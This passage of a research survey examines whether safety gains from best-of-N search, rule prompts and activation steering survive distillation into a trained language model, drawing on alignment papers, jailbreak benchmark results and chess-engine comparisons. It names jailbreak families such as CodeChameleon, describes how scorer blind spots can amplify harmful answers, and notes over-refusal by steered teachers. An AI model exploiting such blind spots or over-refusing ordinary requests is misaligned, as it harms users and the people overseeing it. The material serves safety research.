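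Sessa and colleagues tested the rule about rounds by training a small model to summarize news articles. With a single target, the reward leveled off, sooner for smaller $N$. When they kept updating the model that generated the best-of-2 or best-of-4 target answers, the reward kept rising. These repeated runs reached about the same reward at each KL divergence as the single-target runs with 4, 8 and 16 draws, as the formula predicts. The reward came from the scorer used in training, so the result confirms the formula but doesn't show whether the summaries were good.

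A KL penalty slows the progression. If training minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_N)$ plus $\gamma$ times the divergence from the previous round's model, the exact solution is again a best-of-$M$ distribution, with

$$M = 1 + \frac{N-1}{1+\gamma}$$

For best-of-4 and $\gamma = 2$, $M$ is 2, so five rounds amount to best-of-32 rather than best-of-1,024. In tests on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Sessa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty slowed movement away from the original model and could improve the reward at a given distance from it.

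That penalty only delays the outcome, because its reference model also changes. A penalty tied to the original model can stop the process. *Faster WIND* (2024) analyzes repeated best-of-N distillation as a game between policies and proposes replacing it with a fixed target. According to Dai and Du, this target multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(w/\lambda)$ and rescales, where $w$ is the share of the final model's own answers that the answer equals or beats. Since $w$ lies between 0 and 1, the ratio between two answers' probabilities can grow by at most a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$. For $\lambda = 0.5$, this factor is 7.4, so a harmful answer with an original probability of 1 percent could never rise above about 7 percent.

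If the scorer changes between rounds, the powers no longer multiply, because each round ranks the answers differently. A change can help, but much less if it comes late. In the example above, suppose developers discover the blind spot after one round and correct the scorer so that it ranks the harmful answers last. The next best-of-4 search returns a harmful answer only if all four draws are harmful, which happens about twice in a million searches. If they correct the scorer after three rounds, the next search still returns a harmful answer 5 percent of the time. If they correct it after five, that rises to 99.99 percent, because by then the model produces almost nothing else.

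### Ways of training toward the target

Fine-tuning on the winning answers minimizes the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_N \| \pi_\theta)$. This divergence averages over the answers the search returns, so it is large when the student fails to produce one of them. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_N)$, averages over the student's answers, so it is large when the student produces something the search would almost never return.

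The direction of the divergence matters for safety. In the letter example with the best-of-16 target, a student that still writes the letter in 10 percent of its draws but otherwise keeps the right proportions has a forward divergence of only 0.11 nats, compared with a reverse divergence of 0.78. Imitating winners gives a weak signal about leftover harm because the training data contain almost no examples of what the student should stop doing. More generally, according to Dai and Du, when a student can't match its target, forward training spreads probability over all the good answers and may put some on bad ones, while reverse training avoids bad answers but may drop some of the good ones.

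Three methods published in the summer of 2024 go beyond imitation. BOND, from Google DeepMind, minimizes a weighted sum of the forward and reverse divergences. In its practical form, each step draws one answer from the student and two from an anchor model, whose weights are a running average of the student's. Training raises the probability of the better anchor answer and penalizes the student's answer if it scores below both. In the summarization test, equal weights reduced both divergences, and the student's answers ranked about as high as with reverse training alone and higher than with forward training alone. DeepMind used the method on its Gemma 1.1 models.

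Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, use only the reverse divergence and minimize it by reinforcement learning. They estimate the ranks $F$ beforehand from a fixed sample of answers to each prompt, about 200 in their summarization test, so $N$ becomes a setting that they can raise without drawing more. Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains on both the best and the worst of the $N$ answers. They derive how much more the best-of-N distribution should favor the best answer over the worst than the starting model does. The average gap between the log-probabilities has to widen by

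$$(N-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1}\right)$$

which is about 18 for $N=8$. Training pushes the gap toward this value and not beyond it, whereas in DPO, the preference method described earlier, developers have to choose the strength $\beta$ by trial.

Training on preference pairs can widen the margin between two answers while making both less likely, as already noted for DPO. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability went to very long answers. DPO and a related method nearly doubled the average length at win rates comparable to BoNBoN's. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the winning answer largely fixed this.

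Researchers disagree about which method is best. Gui and colleagues found BoNBoN well ahead on dialogue and summarization. Amini and colleagues found that it did poorly at training a small model to write positive film reviews, and was competitive on summarization only at low sampling temperatures. Each team ran the other methods as baselines, so differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Both found that simply training a model to imitate the winning responses works badly, and in Amini and colleagues' tests, best-of-N search itself still beat every trained model.

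Token-level distillation on the student's own text gives more detailed feedback. The student writes an answer, and at every position a teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student toward those probabilities. The student therefore gets corrections on how to continue after a bad opening of its own, a situation it never sees if it only imitates good answers.

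Best-of-N picks among finished answers, so it doesn't supply such token probabilities. Dai and Du give the formula for a search that redraws until the scorer accepts an answer:

$$\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{\psi(x, y_{\le t})}{\psi(x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\psi$ is the probability that the starting model will finish the text acceptably. Suppose half of a model's answers open with "Sure" and 10 percent of those end safely, while the other half open with "I" and 90 percent of those end safely. Half of all answers then end safely, so the teacher's probability for "Sure" is $0.5 \times 0.1/0.5$, or 10 percent. Computing $\psi$ exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so developers need a model that estimates it, like the scorers of unfinished answers used in tree search. The student is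 therefore also trained on that model's errors.

### Answers, reasoning and instructions

These methods differ in how they train. Developers also choose what to train on, and "distillation" covers at least three different choices.

Distillation can train the student on the chosen answer alone, so the student must go straight from the request to the answer. All the savings in computation come from this version.

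The training examples can include the reasoning that led to the answer. The student then learns to generate reasoning before it replies, which may help it with unfamiliar requests but uses extra tokens every time. Part of the search computation therefore moves into the student's output. If the scorer rated only the final answer, the training data can also include the harmful reasoning that sometimes precedes a refusal.

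Developers can also distill the behavior that an instruction produces, which is called context distillation. The teacher is the same model with an added instruction $c$, such as "refuse to help with defamation and suggest a lawful alternative". The student learns to match $\pi_0(y \mid x, c)$ when it sees only $x$. This requires no scorer or repeated draws, and it can preserve at most the improvement that the instruction brings. Developers can combine it with search by drawing several answers under the instruction, keeping the best, and deleting the instruction from the training example.

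Instead of distilling the search, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), whose work Dai and Du summarize, keep it and train a model to do well when best-of-N selects from its answers. Only one answer in each batch needs to be good, so training can favor variety. Without search, a model that gives an unsafe answer 30 percent of the time on every harmful prompt is much less safe than one that always fails on 5 percent of prompts and never on the others. With best-of-8 and a perfect scorer, the first model fails 0.007 percent of the time, while the second still fails 5 percent of the time. A model trained for search may therefore be a poor choice if anyone is likely to run it without search.

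### The argument that safety carries over

The case for distillation is that the search gives safe answers and the student learns to give the same ones, so the student's answers are safe too. This follows only if the student can represent the target, the data are sufficient to teach it, the training prompts resemble those the student will later receive, and the student learns only what the search selected for.

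The target can be hard to represent, even for a student the same size as the starting model. The search chooses among finished answers, but the student has to choose its first words before the rest of the answer exists, so it must predict from the request where each opening is likely to lead. This is easy for a plain request for a bomb recipe, because recognizing the request is enough. It is harder when the harm depends on details that appear only late in an answer, such as a flaw in a piece of code.

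Enough data may be hard to get when the target rate of harm is very low. If 10,000 winning answers contain no harmful one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent (at 95 percent confidence), which is 20 times the best-of-16 rate in the letter example. The student may well end up safer than its data can establish, but training on that data doesn't guarantee it. The training method also matters. Gui and colleagues had more than 100,000 training dialogues, and imitating winners improved only marginally on the starting model, whereas BoNBoN models reached win rates of around 85 percent, close to the theoretical limit of 89 percent for best-of-8. The training method therefore limited the results more than the number of prompts did. The data can also be uneven. Dai and Du point out that when developers keep every answer that passes a check, each prompt counts in proportion to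 how often the model's answers to it already pass.

Search has its clearest advantage when the prompts in use differ from those in training, because it applies the scorer to each new prompt, while the student has only what it learned from earlier ones. Amini and colleagues tested this by training on Reddit posts about relationships and measuring performance on posts from other forums. They mostly found no significant difference. That is encouraging, but the new posts were still Reddit posts to be summarized, and nobody had picked them to make the model fail, whereas people who write jailbreaks look for prompts that do. If the student reverts to its old behavior on one prompt in a thousand, its average performance barely changes, but attackers will search for that prompt.

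A distilled model can learn more than what was selected. In Gui and colleagues' tests, answer lengths doubled, though nothing in the best-of-N target called for such long answers. They also found that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect large changes in length, so a developer who monitored only that number could have missed the side effect. Winning answers share many features besides safety, such as tone, length and a readiness to refuse, and the training data don't mark which of them made an answer win.

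Even if all four conditions hold, the argument establishes only that the student is as safe as the search.

### Iterated amplification and distillation

The best-known form of the argument is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly. He set it out in a series of essays and, with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018).

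A person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines their answers. This step, called amplification, lets the person and the copies do more together than any of them could alone. In the next step, distillation, a new model learns to produce the combined answer directly. The process then repeats with copies of the new model as the assistants.

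The safety argument is an induction. The first model is weak and safe. A well-meaning person who uses safe assistants makes a safe team. A model that faithfully learns the team's behavior is safe too, and it supplies the assistants for the next team. If forming the team and training the model both preserve safety every time, the models can become far more capable than the person without becoming dangerous.

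Sessa and colleagues say that BOND follows the same principles, with drawing and comparing several answers as the amplification step. The resemblance is partial. BOND uses a fixed scorer, and each round moves the model toward whatever that scorer ranks highest. In Christiano's scheme, a person sets the standard, and that person's judgment grows with the help of better assistants, so the supervision is supposed to improve along with the model.

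Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the proposal in a 2018 essay, *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal*. Among other objections, he doubted that distillation by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights, would produce a system that does only what the training data show. A model can match its teacher on the training questions while working quite differently inside, and then answer other questions differently. The next round builds its team from copies of that model, so the new teacher has the same flaw.

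Another objection is that a team of safe assistants may not itself be safe. Thousands of assistants who each see a small piece of a problem might together carry out reasoning that none of them understands or would approve. Yudkowsky also questioned whether such a team could be capable enough. Some discoveries may require one mind to learn a subject over years, and a team that divides the work into brief, separate tasks might never make them.

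Christiano replied that the scheme needs a student that is trying to help and avoids catastrophic mistakes, not a perfect imitator. In each round, the amplified team, which is more capable than the student, can look for such mistakes by inspecting the student and testing it on deliberately difficult inputs. He also argued that such helpfulness tends to correct itself, since a system that wants to be corrected will help people find its remaining faults. On capability, he expected that very many small steps could reproduce extended thought, and treated this as a question for experiments. The 2018 paper offered only early evidence. Its models learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding shortest paths in a graph, with a simple program standing in for the person.

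The objection about teams barely applies to best-of-N distillation, where the "team" is only a set of independent draws and a ranking. The objection about distillation, that a student also learns things the search didn't select for, applies in full. Christiano's answer to it relies on an overseer that improves every round and looks for the student's failures. A loop with a fixed scorer has no such overseer unless developers add one.

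## How much of the safety gain survives one round

The most direct experiment would distill best-of-N on harmful requests and compare the student's safety with the search's, but researchers have rarely run it. Most of the evidence comes from related cases in which the student imitates a stronger model, a model with safety rules in its prompt, or a model with altered internal activations.

### Measuring retention

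Suppose a starting model gives harmless answers to a share $S_{\text{start}}$ of harmful prompts. With search, or with safety rules in its prompt, the share rises to $S_{\text{search}}$. After training, the model reaches $S_{\text{trained}}$ without either aid. Retention is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{search}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

This working measure is not standard in the literature. It is negative when training has made the model less safe. Calculating it from attack success rates gives the same value.

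Retention means little on a test that is too easy. If the search and the student both score 100, retention is 100 percent, even though they might score differently on harder prompts.

Filtering can push retention above 100 percent. Suppose safety rules raise a model's share of harmless answers from 20 to 80 percent on every prompt, and developers discard the harmful answers before training. A student that imitates the remaining answers exactly will then always answer harmlessly. Its gain is 80 points, compared with 60 for the prompted model, so its retention is 133 percent. But the student was trained to imitate the prompted model plus the filter, and its retention against that combination is 100 percent.

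Low starting rates of harm make estimates of retention imprecise. Suppose search cuts attack success from 50 to 10 percent and the student reaches 14 percent, with 500 independent prompts behind each figure. Retention is 90 percent, give or take about 10 points. If all three rates are ten times lower, retention is still 90 percent, but give or take more than 30 points.

Retention can also be high when the student fails much more often than search does. If search cuts attack success from 50 percent to 1 percent and the student's rate is 3 percent, retention is 96 percent, but the student fails three times as often.

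### Training on reasoning about written rules

The clearest figures come from *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compared models that had safety rules in their prompts with models trained to follow the rules without seeing them. The prompt contained five safety rules based on OpenAI's policies, five general rules about being helpful and informative, and an instruction to check each answer against the relevant rules before giving it.

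The researchers produced the simplest trained model by context distillation. They collected the reasoning and answers that this prompt produced, removed the rules, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. A separate classifier, MD-Judge, then graded the answers to six families of jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, and the retention for both that model and Qwen3-14B.

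| Attack family | Start | Rules in prompt | Trained | Retention | Retention, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 3.3 | 66.4 | 71.1 | 107% | 100% |
| CodeChameleon | 12.8 | 72.8 | 61.2 | 81% | 134% |
| Salad-Attack | 51.8 | 87.2 | 80.2 | 80% | 103% |
| ReNeLLM | 19.0 | 94.0 | 86.2 | 89% | 106% |
| DeepInception | 13.1 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 100% | 100% |
| WildJail | 31.3 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 104% | 101% |
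| Average | 21.88 | 84.42 | 81.11 | 95% | 106% |

Qwen3-14B's average rose from 20.83 to 83.76 with the rules and to 87.39 after training. One round therefore preserved nearly all of the first model's average gain and slightly increased Qwen3-14B's. However, the first model's harmful answers rose from 15.6 percent with the rules to 18.9 percent after training, an increase of about a fifth.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model reasons more easily about rules in its prompt than about rules it has to recall from training. That could explain the first model's results on CodeChameleon, which encrypts a harmful request and embeds it in a programming task. Decrypting the request takes up much of the model's reasoning, and nothing in the prompt then reminds it of the rules. But on the same attack, 66 percent of Qwen3-14B's answers were harmless after training, compared with 50 percent when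 the rules were in its prompt, so the need to recall the rules can't be the full explanation.

Filtering might explain why retention exceeded 100 percent. The researchers filtered the data for their full method, but they don't mention a filter in their short description of this simpler model. Training on thousands of refusals may also have made Qwen3-14B more likely to refuse in general. It refused 14 percent of harmless test prompts after training, up from 6 percent.

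On harmful requests without a jailbreak, the first model's score rose from 60.36 to 99.85 with the rules and was the same after training. Training retained 100 percent of the gain, but the test is too easy to reveal a difference between the two.

In this comparison, the model wrote one answer per prompt without searching over alternatives, whereas STAIR, a related system, uses tree search to find the reasoning it trains on. The trained model still reasons at length before it replies, so distillation saved only the computation needed to read the rules. The researchers tested each model at temperature zero with one answer per prompt, so the tests don't measure how often repeated tries would succeed.

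The full STAR-S method makes the training data harder and filters it. It starts some of the model's reasoning with a flawed passage that the model wrote earlier without the rules, so the model has to correct the error. If the model still doesn't refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and that its earlier reasoning may be wrong. A guard classifier, WildGuard, discards examples that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Training skips the flawed passage, so the model learns only the recovery.

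The trained model then uses the same prompts to generate the next round's data, and the researchers fine-tune the original model again on that data. After two rounds, the average scores were 93.56 for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and 95.81 for Qwen3-14B (one table prints 94.15 for Qwen3-14B, but the model's six scores average 95.81). Measured against the original prompted models, these scores would mean retention of 115 and 119 percent. Hints and filtering had made the training data safer than the prompted models' own answers, so retention above 100 percent doesn't show that a student model can surpass the data it imitates. Scores rose again in a third round.

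The choice of teacher also mattered. Wu, Zhao and colleagues gave the same rules to three larger models and trained the two smaller models on the larger models' filtered reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B scored between 87 and 93, compared with 81 when trained on its own reasoning. Qwen3-14B gained much less, scoring between 87 and 92, compared with 87 when trained on its own reasoning.

### Deliberative alignment and the choice of teacher

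OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced training on reasoning about rules after removing the rules from the prompt. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each conversation, it adds the relevant part of its safety specification to the prompt, has the model generate reasoning and an answer, and then removes the specification. A reward model with access to the specification filters the results, and OpenAI fine-tunes on what remains. It then uses reinforcement learning with the same reward model to improve the reasoning further.

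OpenAI reports that its o1 model refused more jailbreaks and fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. It didn't compare o1 with the same model given the specification, so the results don't show what share of the safety gain survived distillation.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested how well the method works when a stronger reasoning model teaches a weaker one that doesn't normally reason. They used seven teachers and six students, and they tested each student on three sets of harmful prompts. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. These are the attack success rates of two students on StrongREJECT:

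| Teacher | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 19.1% | 16.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 35.1% | 11.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 28.1% | 17.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 20.4% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 45.0% | 19.8% |

The 8-billion-parameter teacher produced the safest version of both students. The 70-billion-parameter teacher made the small Llama model much less safe than it had been, and QwQ, also used as a teacher, did the same to the larger Qwen model. But training on the reasoning of a much smaller teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, roughly halved the larger Qwen model's performance on mathematics and general knowledge. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and graded the students, so the safety grades aren't an independent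 check.

Pathmanathan and Huang then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt from the distilled students. On many of the prompts where a student's first answer was harmful, more than half of its answers were safe. The students had learned to answer these prompts safely but didn't do so consistently, so best-of-N can help.

The researchers chose among the eight answers by comparing activations rather than using a guard classifier. They had noticed that when a distilled student gave a harmful answer, its activations tended to resemble those of the same model before distillation. Their method therefore runs each answer through both versions and returns the answer whose final-token activations differ most between them.

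This best-of-8 search cut attack success by an average of 28.2, 31.3 and 35.4 percent on the three test sets. These are relative reductions, so a student that had failed 20 percent of the time would fail about 13 or 14 percent. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9, 35.3 and 48.0 percent. The search also lowered mathematics scores by 7.6 percent and general knowledge scores by 11.4 percent before reinforcement learning, and by 5.3 and 9.7 percent after it.

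The effect of search varied widely around the averages. With the 14-billion-parameter teacher, search cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 11.8 to 1.5 percent for the larger Qwen student. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, it raised the rate from 22.6 to 31.9 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

Choosing the answer the student was most confident in, a method that works in mathematics, raised attack success by 46 to 87 percent on the three test sets. Search gave almost no further protection against an attacker who rewrote the request after each failure. Distillation had cut that attack's success on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from 68 to 18 percent, and it stayed at 18 percent with search.

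The students learned from larger models that had policies in their prompts, not from a best-of-N search, so the gains don't measure what a student loses when it imitates best-of-N. They do show that a search after distillation can still recover some safety.

### Safe training data that made students less safe

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on the answers of a much safer teacher made the student models less safe. The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, then tested them on a different set of harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. Attacks on the teacher succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. The last column gives the results of a second run, which used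 only simple refusals.

| Student | Start | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |

Llama's change in the first run was within the variation between training runs, but the increases for Qwen and Gemma were not. Gemma's result also held when the researchers trained all of its weights instead of a small added set. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

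Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. About a third of the teacher's answers were what they call boundary cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or a measured reply to an unsafe role-play. These answers are harmless but engage with the request, so a student may learn to engage without learning where to stop. The researchers also suggest that students amplify the teacher's few mistakes, and that narrow training erases some of what the students had learned earlier.

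The evidence is strongest that the boundary cases made the students less safe. When the researchers left them out, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training, closing about 70 and 64 percent of the gap to the teacher, respectively. Gemma was still less safe than before training, so something else also harmed it. All three students' scores on school mathematics fell with or without the boundary cases, which supports the idea that training erased earlier abilities. The experiment didn't separately test whether students amplify a teacher's mistakes.

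The students saw o1-mini's final answers but not its reasoning, so they would have to work out for themselves why the teacher discussed one sensitive request and refused another. The simple refusals require less of this judgment, which may be one reason they transferred better.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that distillation can weaken a student's safety even when the training data are unrelated to harmful requests. They trained small models to match the token probabilities of larger models from the same family on ordinary instructions. In one version they wrapped the training text in a chat template, the special markers that separate a user's messages from the model's, and in the other they left the markers out. They tested every model with the chat template, the way people would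 use the models.

Training with the template made Gemma-2-2B much more likely to fulfill unsafe requests. On SORRY-Bench, the model fulfilled 16.0 percent of them before training, 19.2 percent after training without the template, and 51.4 percent after training with it. But training with the template also improved instruction-following more, so leaving it out gives up some of the benefit of distillation.

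Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the damage requires the template on both the teacher's and the student's side, although they attribute it mainly to the student's. Gemma fulfilled 18.3 percent of the unsafe requests when only it had the template, 16.9 percent when only its teacher did, and 51.4 percent when both did. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with the template did just as much damage, at 53.2 percent, so the problem isn't specific to distillation. If developers distill a safety search, a later round of training on harmless tasks could undo the gain.

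Training on the student's own text, called on-policy distillation, may avoid some of these failures. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a teacher with safety built into its original training and a student of the same size without that training. On-policy distillation brought the student closest to the teacher's safety. Off-policy distillation, which trains on the teacher's text, could leave the student less safe than ordinary safety training did. The paper's explanation is that only on-policy training corrects the student's own mistakes.

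### Prompted and steered teachers

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also trains on the student's own text, but it creates the teacher from the student. It compares the model's internal activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding this direction to the activations at every token, which is called activation steering, makes the model refuse almost everything. The steered model becomes the teacher.

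The student writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. At each position in an answer, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, but only for 50 tokens associated with refusing, such as "illegal" and "unethical". Leaving out the other tokens is meant to protect the model's general abilities. The table shows average attack success across seven benchmarks. The prompted version had a short instruction never to produce harmful content. Retention compares the student with its steered teacher.

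| Model | Start | Prompted | Steered teacher | Student | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.74% | 0.07% | 0.91% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 4.46% | 0.00% | 1.48% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 2.44% | 0.00% | 4.06% | 23% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 0.69% | 0.00% | 3.54% | 6% |

The seven scores for the Qwen2.5-7B student actually average 1.60 percent, not the printed 1.48, which would make its retention 65 percent.

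The Qwen models kept about two-thirds of the steered teacher's gain, and the Llama models kept much less. The researchers trained the Llama models at one-tenth the learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. Each Llama student was also less safe than the same model with the short instruction in its prompt.

The instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's attack success by only 0.13 points, so distilling it could have gained almost nothing. The SafeSteer student improved by about 3 points, which would give a retention of more than 2,000 percent. Retention is therefore meaningless as a measure when the original intervention barely works.

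Full retention wouldn't be desirable here, because the steered teachers refused nearly all harmless requests, including one about how to clean a showerhead. The Qwen2.5-7B student refused 2.7 percent of them, up from 1.4 percent before training. It learned much of its teacher's safety and little of its over-refusal, but a score based only on harmful prompts would rank the teacher higher.

### Best-of-N and its own student

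None of these experiments distills best-of-N into a model and then compares that model with best-of-N on harmful prompts. Such comparisons appear to be rare, so there is no well-established figure for how much of best-of-N's safety gain survives one round of distillation.

Dai and Du point out that one round can at best make the student as good as the starting model with best-of-N. The earlier tests by Amini, Gui and their colleagues came closest to comparing the two directly, but they measured performance on dialogue, summaries and film reviews, not safety.

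The 95 and 106 percent figures from STAR-S probably overstate what best-of-N distillation would achieve. A written rule applies to the request, so the model can use it before it starts to answer. Best-of-N scores finished answers, so the student model has the harder task of predicting which answers would score well.

A direct test would compare the starting model and its distilled student, each with and without best-of-N search, on the same new prompts. It would need an independent judge and many samples per prompt to separate occasional failures from consistent ones. Comparing the student without search to the starting model with search would show how much of the safety gain distillation keeps. Adding search to the student would show whether distillation and search remove the same failures.

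## What is lost when search is replaced by a trained model

Retention is an average over many prompts, so it can be high even when the student has lost the whole gain on some of them. The shortfall on a particular input is called the amortization gap. The term comes from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), a paper about networks that describe data such as images with a short internal code. The system can search for the best code for each image separately, which is slow, or use a second network, the encoder, trained to produce a code in one pass. The encoder is trained once, and the work of training it is amortized, or spread, over all later images.

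The paper splits the resulting error in two. The approximation gap is the error that remains even with the best code of the permitted kind, and the amortization gap is the extra error from using the encoder's prediction instead of that code. On images of handwritten digits, the two gaps were about equal. On a harder set of small color photographs, the amortization gap was much larger.

The same split works for unsafe answers. Let $u_S(x)$ be the probability that the search returns an unsafe answer to prompt $x$, and $u_\theta(x)$ the probability that the student gives one in a single draw:

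$$u_\theta(x) = \underbrace{u_S(x)}_{\text{left by the search}} + \underbrace{u_\theta(x)-u_S(x)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

In the earlier letter example, search cuts the rate of harmful answers from 50 to 6.25 percent. Suppose a student matches the search on 95 prompts out of 100 and always complies on the other five. Its average rate of harmful answers is 4.7 percentage points higher than the search's, so its retention is 89 percent. But an attacker who finds those five prompts succeeds every time.

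### Where the gap comes from

A student may be too small to represent what the search does. In the autoencoder experiments, a larger encoder reduced the total error, mostly by shrinking the amortization gap. But *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder can be too flexible, fitting its training examples closely and then doing worse on new ones. More capacity therefore doesn't make up for too few training examples, and can make results on new ones worse.

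Developers can partly tell why the student fails by looking at which prompts it fails on. Failures on the training prompts suggest that it has too little capacity or was trained poorly. If it handles those but fails on new prompts of the same kind, it probably had too few examples. If it fails only on other kinds of prompts, the training set didn't cover them.

The remaining cause is that search can use more computation on a difficult prompt, and more data may not fix this. Suppose a user asks for help finding a cousin's new address for a surprise party. A court order and a recent change of name, mentioned far apart in a long message, suggest that the "cousin" is a former partner in hiding. The model connects these details and declines in one sample out of twenty. In the others, it offers tips for finding the address.

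The starting model, answering once, declines this prompt 5 percent of the time. Best-of-20 therefore draws at least one alert answer with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. The scorer can then pick that answer fairly easily, because it spells out a danger the scorer might have missed on its own. Training on this prompt could in principle raise the single-answer rate to 64 percent, but the next attacker will use a different story. If training has only raised the student's rate on new disguises from 5 to 10 percent, the amortization gap on such a prompt is 54 points.

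A search that redraws until the scorer accepts an answer would need 20 draws on average for the disguised request (assuming the scorer rejects the search tips) and hardly more than one for a plain request for a bomb recipe. A student that answers directly uses the same computation per token in both cases. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes a compromise for autoencoders, in which the trained network makes the first guess and a search refines it for each input. The equivalent here is to run the search on the student's answers. If each draw has a 10 percent chance of catching the disguised request, best-of-20 would catch it 88 percent of the time.

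### Game-playing networks without their search

Games give the clearest measurements of what a network loses without its search. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network alone played the move it ranked highest. A 400-point Elo lead means winning about 91 percent of the points, so a gap of 2,130 leaves the network with practically no chance against the full system. The network alone was still almost as strong as the first AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had used search to beat the European champion.

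In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to distill chess search as completely as they could. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without looking further ahead.

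The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. The table gives ratings from a separate tournament among programs. A network can play alone either by choosing a move directly or by rating the result of each move.

| System | Network chooses a move | Network rates each move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
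| Transformer and its teacher, Stockfish | – | 2299 | 2711 |

A gap of 412 points means the transformer's expected score against its teacher is about 9 percent. Comparisons between rows are rough because the systems differ in training, size and the information they receive about earlier moves.

On chess puzzles, the transformer solved 95.4 percent and Stockfish solved 99.8 percent. This loss looks much smaller, but it means the transformer failed 23 times as often as Stockfish.

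Limited capacity explains part of the gap. The rating rose from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million, but doubling the size to 270 million added only 40 points. The larger networks overfitted when trained on 10,000 games but not when trained on 100,000. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks designed for chess that beat Ruoss and colleagues' networks of similar size while using less computation, so the general-purpose design also caused some of the loss. It is not known whether a larger network of the same design could match Stockfish.

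The type of training data mattered too. In smaller tests, a network trained on estimates for every move solved 83.3 percent of the puzzles, while one trained only to copy Stockfish's best move solved 65.7 percent. Most of the difference seems to come from having more data, since each position supplies about 30 estimates but only one best move. Fine-tuning only on winning answers similarly wastes the data from the other answers.

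Stockfish's results suggest how much search gains from dividing time adaptively among moves. As the teacher, Stockfish searched every legal move for a fixed 50 milliseconds. When it had about the same total time per position but could divide it freely among the moves, its rating rose from 2711 to 2935.

The transformer also had trouble converting winning positions into wins. It gave many moves a nearly 100 percent chance of winning, so it could switch between plans without completing any. In these positions, the researchers had Stockfish check the leading moves and choose among them, which restored some of the search.

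The transformer's Lichess rating was 2299 against other programs, almost 600 points lower than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: people resign lost games while programs play on; the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish an occasional tactical mistake more severely. If the last reason is right, attackers looking for jailbreaks could similarly exploit a distilled model's occasional mistakes.

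A network can evidently learn much of what a search computes, and it's reasonable to expect the same for safety. But we can't estimate the size of the loss from results in games, because a safety scorer can be wrong, unlike the rules of a game. Part of a student's shortfall may therefore be mistakes it failed to copy, as with the SafeSteer students that learned little of their teacher's over-refusal. Also, a student only has to recognize a plainly harmful request, but the disguised request about the cousin is closer to a difficult chess position, and whoever wrote it chose the wording to hide what matters.

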